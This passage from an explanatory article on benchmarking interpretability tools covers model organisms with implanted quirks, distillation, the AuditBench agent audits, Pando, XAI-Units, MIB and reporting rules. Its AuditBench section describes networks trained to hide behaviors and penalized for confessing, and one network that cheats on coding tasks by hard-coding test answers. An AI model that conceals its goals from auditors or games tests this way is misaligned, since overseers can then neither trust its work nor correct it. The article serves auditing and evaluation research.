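The matching was loosest for Italian food. The OLMo rates range from 9.2% to 14.5%, and the untrained network already had a rate of 3.0%, so training added 6.2 points in one network and 11.5 in another, though some of this gap is sampling error. The judge that detected the behavior was also less accurate here, disagreeing with the reference labels in 11% of cases, compared with about 1% for the other two behaviors.

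Rebuilding the submarine networks from new examples made them harder to read, but it also changed how often they expressed the behavior. The rate for mixed transcripts fell from 76.6% to 67.8%, so weaker behavior may be part of the reason in that case. The two networks trained on preference pairs are better evidence, because they expressed the behavior more often than the originals and were still harder to read.

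Two networks can also differ in ways that a single rate doesn't measure. They might mention submarines equally often, one in passing and the other at length. In the blog post *The Model Organism Lottery*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, the researchers say they suspect such differences remain. They had found that the OLMo submarine networks trained on documents mentioned submarines in ordinary text on other subjects, a difference large enough that they excluded those networks from the main results.

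### Learning the behavior from another network

Szablewski and colleagues then used the organisms as teachers. In distillation, a student network learns from a teacher's answers. Each student had a different base network from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base network can pick up the teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Each combination of behavior and base network had seven trained teachers and one that only had an instruction in its prompt. They trained students both with and without unrelated data, for a total of 96 students.

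| Networks | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

The students' expression rates averaged 1.6 percentage points below their teachers', a gap that is probably too small to explain such a drop. All the students learned from transcripts, so the large differences between them probably come from what their teachers wrote.

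Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a trace of the training data's unnatural style, whereas a student learns the behavior from a teacher's ordinary answers. The students of prompted teachers don't fit this explanation well, because they also learned from a network's own answers, yet oracles detected their behavior unusually often. But the comparison is confounded, because the behavior also appeared in up to 12.5% of prompted teachers' unrelated answers, and some of their students were easy to detect from their text alone.

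Almost all of these successes also depended on the reference network. Without it, the logit lens score for submarines fell from 68.7% to 0.001%. The oracles' accuracy on the Italian-food organisms varied greatly with the training method when they had a reference, but was about the same for every organism when they didn't. Someone auditing a new network may have no version of it that lacks the behavior to use as a reference.

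### Tools in the hands of an agent

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools help an investigator who can also talk to the network. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring Russia's interests. They used either transcripts or documents to teach the behavior, then trained the network to hide it, either by imitating answers that reveal nothing or by a method that also penalizes confessions.

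The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the network and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per network and tool. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The next table shows the average change in success rate with five tools that read or alter activations: SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering.

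| Behavior learned from | Hiding learned by | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Penalty | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Penalty | −3.8 points |

The losses could be due to chance. Each comparison uses 224 runs with chat alone, so the success rate in those runs could have a standard error of about three percentage points. The gain in the first row is more convincing, but it may be partly due to tuning, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 networks that had all learned by imitation to hide.

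The success of tools that use only text depended even more on the network. The most successful tool had a second language model write many openings, which the network continued as plain text outside the chat format. On networks trained on documents, success reached 86.6% when they had learned to hide by imitation and 82.6% when they had been penalized for confessing. The format plausibly helped because documents are plain text too. On networks trained on transcripts and penalized for confessing, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

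A tool could also find the right evidence without helping the agent. In one network that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding test answers, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Other tools made the agent miss things it would have found alone. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of conversations that an automated auditor called Petri had held with the network. In 64 runs on networks that defer to users, the agent identified the behavior 41 times with the summaries, up from 17 without them. But on networks with a strong concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Steering the networks toward honesty lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered networks reported faults they did not have. These results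 may change with a more capable agent.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behavior but did not match it across training methods, so document-trained networks may have been easier to audit partly because they showed their behavior more strongly. Differences in strength between networks can't explain why one tool beats another on the same network, but they could explain why a tool helps on some networks and not others, if it works only when the behavior is strong.

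### Networks with known rules

An agent may also succeed because the network reveals the answer in conversation. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls this by training networks to give true explanations of their decisions, false ones or none. Each of the 720 networks, all based on Gemma 2 2B, uses a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields, such as a car's color and horsepower. The rule depends on one to four of the fields, and a false explanation names only fields that the rule doesn't use.

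A language model saw ten inputs with the network's decisions on them, then predicted the network's decisions on 90 others. Besides the ten examples, it received the network's own explanations, the output of one tool, or nothing. The table gives the accuracy of its predictions. RelP is an attribution method that combines gradients with propagation rules like those of LRP.

| Additional information | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
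|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Network's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE latents chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The network's explanation goes from the best source of information to the worst when training makes it false. The order of the tools changes less. RelP leads the other tools in all three columns, and Zhong and colleagues found similar rankings with 3 to 50 example decisions. But all 720 networks share the same base model, training method and kind of rule, so an interaction between tool and network was less likely to appear than in the other studies.

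The gains are also small. A simple program that used the fact that the rules were decision trees, but nothing from inside the network, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, about the same as the plain gradient.

Zhong and colleagues derived a limit on how much any tool can add. Let *Y* be the network's decision on a new input, *W* the tool's output, and *K* everything else the investigator knows, including the network's explanation. For the best possible predictor,

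gain in accuracy ≤ √[½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *K*)]

where *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* beyond what *K* already does. If it is 0.005 (in natural units), the gain can't exceed five percentage points, and if it is zero, the tool is useless. The formula describes adding a tool to an explanation, whereas the experiment gave each predictor one or the other. The table therefore can't show whether RelP would have improved on the 81.8% from true explanations.

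To see what the tools were reading, Zhong and colleagues scored the importance of five fields in 80 networks that decide whether to buy a car. They then calculated how much of the variance in each tool's scores came from three sources:

| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
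| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents, weighted by rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE latents chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gives some field names high scores and others low ones, largely regardless of the rule the network has learned. Subtracting each field's average score would remove this bias but wouldn't make the tool useful, because the rule accounts for only about 4% of the remaining variance. SAE latents chosen by gradient have almost no such bias and still reveal nothing about the rule, so a tool can also fail for other reasons.

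### Is narrow training still a useful minimum test?

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are unrealistic but argue that a tool's failures on them are still informative. A tool that can't find a simple rule over ten labelled fields is unlikely to find a subtle goal that nobody planted. A comment on the blog post *Three types of model organism* describes a similar asymmetry, in which a model organism can show that a failure exists but can never rule failures out.

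This argument holds only if the organism is easier for the tool than the real case. That is probably true for tools that look for a topic in unrelated text, because narrow training tends to make the topic active everywhere. A commenter on *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also considers the behaviors of such organisms more prominent than is ideal for testing audits. If an oracle can't detect a fixation on submarines under these conditions, we have little reason to trust it to detect a better-hidden one.

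*Pando* is less clearly a minimum test for the logit lens and SAEs. All ten fields appear in every prompt, so the network is likely to represent "color" whether or not its rule uses color. A tool that detects which concepts are present can't distinguish the two cases. It might still detect a hidden fixation whose topic is absent from the prompt, as the logit lens did for submarines when used with a reference network. *Pando* suits attribution methods much better, because they measure how much each part of the input affects the decision.

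A tool can also fail because of the particular version used. Szablewski and colleagues tried an SAE on 12 Gemma organisms, and only one score was above the noise. The SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on the network before the network learned the behavior. A larger SAE, or one trained on the organism itself, might have done better.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much easier narrow training makes a test. *Narrow finetuning is different* gives the example of a study of password-locked networks, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. The study measured how many training examples it takes to unlock that ability without the password. One of the study's authors replied that, on a toy task, fine-tuned locks were indeed more fragile than locks trained from scratch. The author's best guess was that the study understated the number of examples needed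 by a factor of 2 to 10.

Narrow training is also realistic for some networks. Cloud and Slocum point out that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data and deploy the result. An auditor of such a network might have the original model as a reference, as in Szablewski and colleagues' main experiments.

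## What does a fair benchmark of interpretability tools require?

If the ranking of tools can change from one network to another, a benchmark that tests a single network can only show which tool works best on that network. Most people who consult a benchmark want to use the tool on a different network, so the designers have to decide in advance which other networks the result should apply to.

A fair comparison of two circuit discovery tools needs a more specific claim than "tool A is better than tool B". For example, researchers could test whether, on language models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, A's circuits reproduce the network's answers more closely than B's circuits of the same size. The tools are the objects of measurement, and the networks, tasks, prompts and seeds are facets, the conditions under which the tools are measured. The claim also determines the test. Because this one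 is about reproducing the network's answers, the test runs each circuit alone instead of removing it from the network.

Next, the researchers run both tools on each of several networks, which is called a crossed design. They should leave out any network that can't do the task, since it has no successful computation to find. Both tools should get the same prompts and the same amount of tuning, on data that the final test doesn't use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, provides separate prompts for discovery and tuning, then scores tools on a private set. For indirect object identification, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test prompts.

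A benchmark often can't give every tool both the same amount of data and the same computing time. Testing every edge exactly is so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it than for faster tools. Equal data is better for judging the methods, while equal time is more useful to someone with limited computing time. Benchmark designers should state which one they held equal.

The benchmark also needs null conditions, such as random circuits and networks with random weights. But many different circuits can outperform every null condition and reproduce the output perfectly. To find out whether a tool picks the right components, researchers need networks whose workings they already know. Model organisms don't fully meet this need, because their trainers know the behavior but usually not the components that produce it.

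### Networks built by hand

The most certain answers come from networks whose weights are set by design rather than trained, either by a compiler that translates a short program into weights or by a researcher who chooses them directly. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) chose the weights directly in *XAI-Units* to test attribution methods. Each of their small networks isolates one behavior, much as a unit test checks one function. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data and ran the same methods on both kinds.

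In one test, some inputs cancel the effect of others. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME, sparse version | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

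Integrated Gradients performs much worse than Shapley value sampling on the hand-built network, but about as well on the trained one. In the hand-built network, a canceled input leaves the hidden layer with a gradient of zero, so gradient methods assign no importance to either input. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves some gradients intact. A hand-built network can therefore be harder for a tool than an ordinary one, and a tool that fails on it may still succeed elsewhere.

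Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate an input's average effect over all possible orders of adding the inputs, so the large gap between them must come from how they estimate it. In a separate experiment on text, Shapley value sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods, so some of its accuracy may come from extra computation.

Another test exposed a software fault. Some inputs in this test add the same amount to every class's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a method should give them no credit. Six of the seven methods had an error of zero on the hand-built network, but DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applies one of DeepLIFT's normalization steps to the wrong output. With the step in the right place, the error was zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had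 an error of 0.002, among the lowest, so a benchmark of trained networks would not have revealed the problem.

Knowing every weight doesn't settle which attribution is correct. If a network outputs 1 only when inputs *a* and *b* are both 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1. A method can credit each input with 1, or split the output and credit each with 0.5. XAI-Units derives most of its expected attributions by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, which favors methods that define importance in a similar way.

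### A known circuit and four ordinary models

One compromise is to train a network to contain a given circuit. The designer specifies which connections should matter, and training finds weights that meet the specification. InterpBench is a collection of such networks, and Mueller and colleagues trained one in the same style for indirect object identification. Because they know which edges belong to its circuit, they can use AUROC to measure how well a tool ranks those edges above the others.

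MIB's circuit track combines this network with four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. For the ordinary models, nobody knows the right circuit, so the score depends on behavior. If *m* measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer, then

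faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)] / [*m*(full network) − *m*(empty circuit)]

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full network. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and 1. A perfect tool would score 0. This method avoids having to choose one circuit size, a choice that caused much of the disagreement in Mahale's study.

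However, the area mostly measures large circuits, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. A tool whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upward would score about 0.07. This would match the best averages in the benchmark, even though the tool would be useless for finding circuits small enough to read.

The next table gives results for some of the tools. EAP-IG comes in two versions: one averages the gradient over steps between two inputs, and the other over steps between two sets of activations.

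| Tool | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, indirect object (lower is better) | Qwen, indirect object (lower is better) | Llama, hard science questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
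| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Exact edge patching is the best tool on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit. Across the ten tools that Mueller and colleagues tested on both, the correlation between the two rankings is about zero, or 0.35 without exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching scored poorly on the known circuit because it was run on fewer examples. There is probably another cause, because noise from a small sample would push the AUROC toward 0.5, and exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 is well below that.

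The columns may disagree because the known circuit is a bad guide to ordinary models, or because the score changes along with the network. The known circuit's column measures whether a tool finds the right edges, while the others measure whether its circuits behave like the full network. Measuring that behavior on the known circuit as well would separate the two explanations.

Mueller and colleagues found that tools that replace activations with values from a contrasting input did better on ordinary models than tools that replace them with averages. They expected this because the test also uses contrasting inputs. On the known circuit, where the score depends only on finding the right edges, EAP did slightly better with averages. Some of the advantage of contrasting inputs on ordinary models may therefore come from the match between the tool and the test.

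### A proposed variable in an ordinary model

In MIB's other track, a tool has to find the part of the activations that holds a proposed step in the computation. For addition, the step is a variable that records whether to carry a 1. Mueller and colleagues run the network on 17 + 25 but replace that part with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the tool found the right part, the network should output 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

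The best tool was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions from examples of what each swap should do. When Gemma answered easy science questions, the variable was the right answer's position among the choices. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 76%, selected neurons 63%, selected SAE latents 54% and the whole activation vector 43%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for this purpose. They treat DAS as an upper reference point for the other tools, because only DAS learns its directions from the proposed variable.

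Averaging over layers matters here. When the variable was the answer itself, DAS averaged 88% and replacing the whole vector averaged 63%, but at their best layers whole-vector replacement scored 100% and DAS 94%. Replacing the whole vector works at a layer where the vector carries little besides the answer. A benchmark that reported only the best layer would have ranked whole-vector replacement first, even though it does not locate the variable within the vector.

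All the tools did badly on the carry variable in Gemma, averaging 29% to 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They point out that Gemma may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form none of the tools can find. A low score on an ordinary network can therefore mean either that the tool failed or that the proposed answer was wrong.

Hand-built test networks are best for finding faults in a tool, because a wrong output has few other explanations. Ordinary networks are better for predicting which tool will be useful in practice, although the right answer is less certain. Averaging results from both would produce a number that isn't useful for either purpose.

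### How many networks, and how many seeds?

Suppose each tool runs on the same *n* networks with *s* seeds per network. With V(nt) for the interaction and V(e) for the remainder, as before, the difference between two tools' averages has the variance

2 × [V(nt)/*n* + V(e)/(*n*·*s*)]

The factor of 2 is there because both averages contain error. The standard error is the square root of this variance. The earlier constructed example had an interaction component of 23 and a remainder of 2, which gives:

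| Networks | Seeds per network | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 |

The three tools in the example averaged 66, 60 and 54. With the original three networks and two seeds, the gap of 6 between neighboring tools is only 1.5 standard errors. Running a hundred seeds on one network would barely help. The researchers would need about 13 networks, with one seed each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 at the 5% significance level.

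Adding a network usually takes more resources than adding a seed, since someone has to set up the network and perhaps train an SAE on it. Even so, with these components, a second seed is worthwhile only if the setup takes more than 23 times the resources of one run. A larger remainder would make extra seeds more worthwhile.

If the researchers care only about the three networks they tested, the networks are a fixed facet. The standard error then drops from 4.0 to 0.8, but the researchers can't generalize the result to other networks.

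### Which networks do they stand for?

The formula also assumes that the networks are independent draws from the population the claim covers. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that interpretability researchers rarely specify this population. Developers release networks for commercial reasons or for particular research projects, so the available networks are not a representative sample of all possible combinations of architecture, starting weights and training data.

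MIB's four models come from four developers and range from 117 million to 8 billion parameters, but each is a different size and comes from a single training run. If a tool does badly on one of them, the cause could be the model's size, training data, architecture or random initialization.

Choosing ten models from one family would make size easier to study but provide less independent evidence. Suppose half of the interaction variance in the constructed example is common to the whole family. Averaging over more members of the family doesn't reduce that half, so the standard error with ten networks is 5.1 instead of 2.2, about what two unrelated networks would give.

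Suites of networks trained from several seeds solve part of the problem. Trott used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads appeared in all the networks after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Their growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These values are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will have a high correlation. The layer in which the heads appeared varied much more. In the smallest network, for example, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

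A benchmark that tests whether a tool finds such a head therefore needs a separate answer for each seed. With several seeds per size, researchers can also measure how much a tool's lead changes when only the seed changes. But these 36 networks are all very small and share an architecture and a training set, so researchers can't use them to learn how the tools would compare on larger models, other architectures or other training data. Trott also names OLMo 2 as a suitable suite and calls for more open networks trained under controlled conditions.

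### Proposed reporting rules

Several groups have proposed rules for reporting interpretability results. The table compares four sets from 2025 and 2026.

| Proposal | What to vary | What to compare with | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Passages by default, or the corpus or explainer | Chance overlap between lists of top latents | ICC of at least 0.5, overlap at least twice chance |
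| Noël | Prompts | Directions without content | Generalizability coefficient of 0.80 |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Seeds, data, checkpoints and settings | Null networks, shuffled labels | None |
| Barez and colleagues | Seeds, settings and paraphrases | Random directions or components, simpler methods | None |

All four require researchers to repeat the measurement under other reasonable choices and compare it with a baseline. They also prefer full reporting to a single favorable number. Noël recommends publishing the score for every prompt, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people, including any poor results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers should state how badly even the best explanation fits and, if several fit equally well, report all of them.

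None of the four sets a minimum number of networks for comparing tools. The checklist from van der Ben and colleagues covers the corpus, sampling method, number of draws, explainer and at least one measure of stability. It omits the language model that grades the descriptions, which they kept fixed in their experiments.

Their stability test is also designed for single latents. By default it repeats the scoring with new passages, and all four of their metrics fail it on both networks. But average detection scores hardly changed between sets of passages, so a paper that compares only averages could fail the test and still be sound. Researchers should test the stability of the scores they report, whether those are averages or scores for single latents.

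The thresholds are conventions, and some of the measures have flaws. For example, Barez and colleagues define sensitivity to settings as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the mean. Trying more settings can widen the range but never narrow it, so a tool will tend to look less stable when researchers test it more thoroughly.

A higher reliability coefficient isn't always an improvement either. When Noël corrected the evaluation-awareness scores of seven networks for the scores that meaningless directions achieve, the coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484, so the networks became easier to rank. But the ranking reflected how poorly their probes performed: two of the four Qwen2.5 networks had negative average scores after the correction, meaning their real directions did worse than meaningless ones.

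Rules can also overfit the data that inspired them. Noël at first recommended leaving out the first and last layers, then tested this recommendation on framings that had not informed it. The effect on the coefficient could have been anything from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation. Benchmark designers could likewise test their own rules on networks they have set aside.

The resources required vary widely. Noël's main measurements took about six hours on one consumer graphics processor, because no step required training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that rotating activations or shuffling labels requires at most one more pass through the network, and that resampling can reuse stored activations. Barez and colleagues concede that their full set of tests, especially the experiments with people, may require too many resources for large studies.

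Some work needs lighter rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory studies, which look for hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. A researcher who browses SAE latents for ideas doesn't need a comparison with 20 null networks until they claim that one of those ideas is true.

### When to publish an overall ranking

An overall ranking is reasonable when the same tool leads almost everywhere. In MIB's track on causal variables, DAS had the best average over layers in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was the carry variable in Gemma, where no tool did better than chance.

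In the circuit track, by contrast, Mueller and colleagues report that the input version of EAP-IG performs best on average. Its average score over the 11 combinations of ordinary model and task was 0.068, compared with 0.075 for EAP and 0.095 for the activation version of EAP-IG (lower is better). But its lead over the activation version comes entirely from Llama on the two sets of science questions, and plain EAP would have the best average if Qwen on indirect objects were left out. Llama also accounts for five of the 11 combinations and GPT-2 for only one, so the average gives Llama five times as much weight as GPT-2, which few readers would notice.

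Because the differences are so small and variable, a leaderboard should list EAP and both versions of EAP-IG as tied and show their scores for each model and task. Someone planning to study a model like Llama could then see that the activation version did much worse than the others on science questions, which an overall rank would hide.
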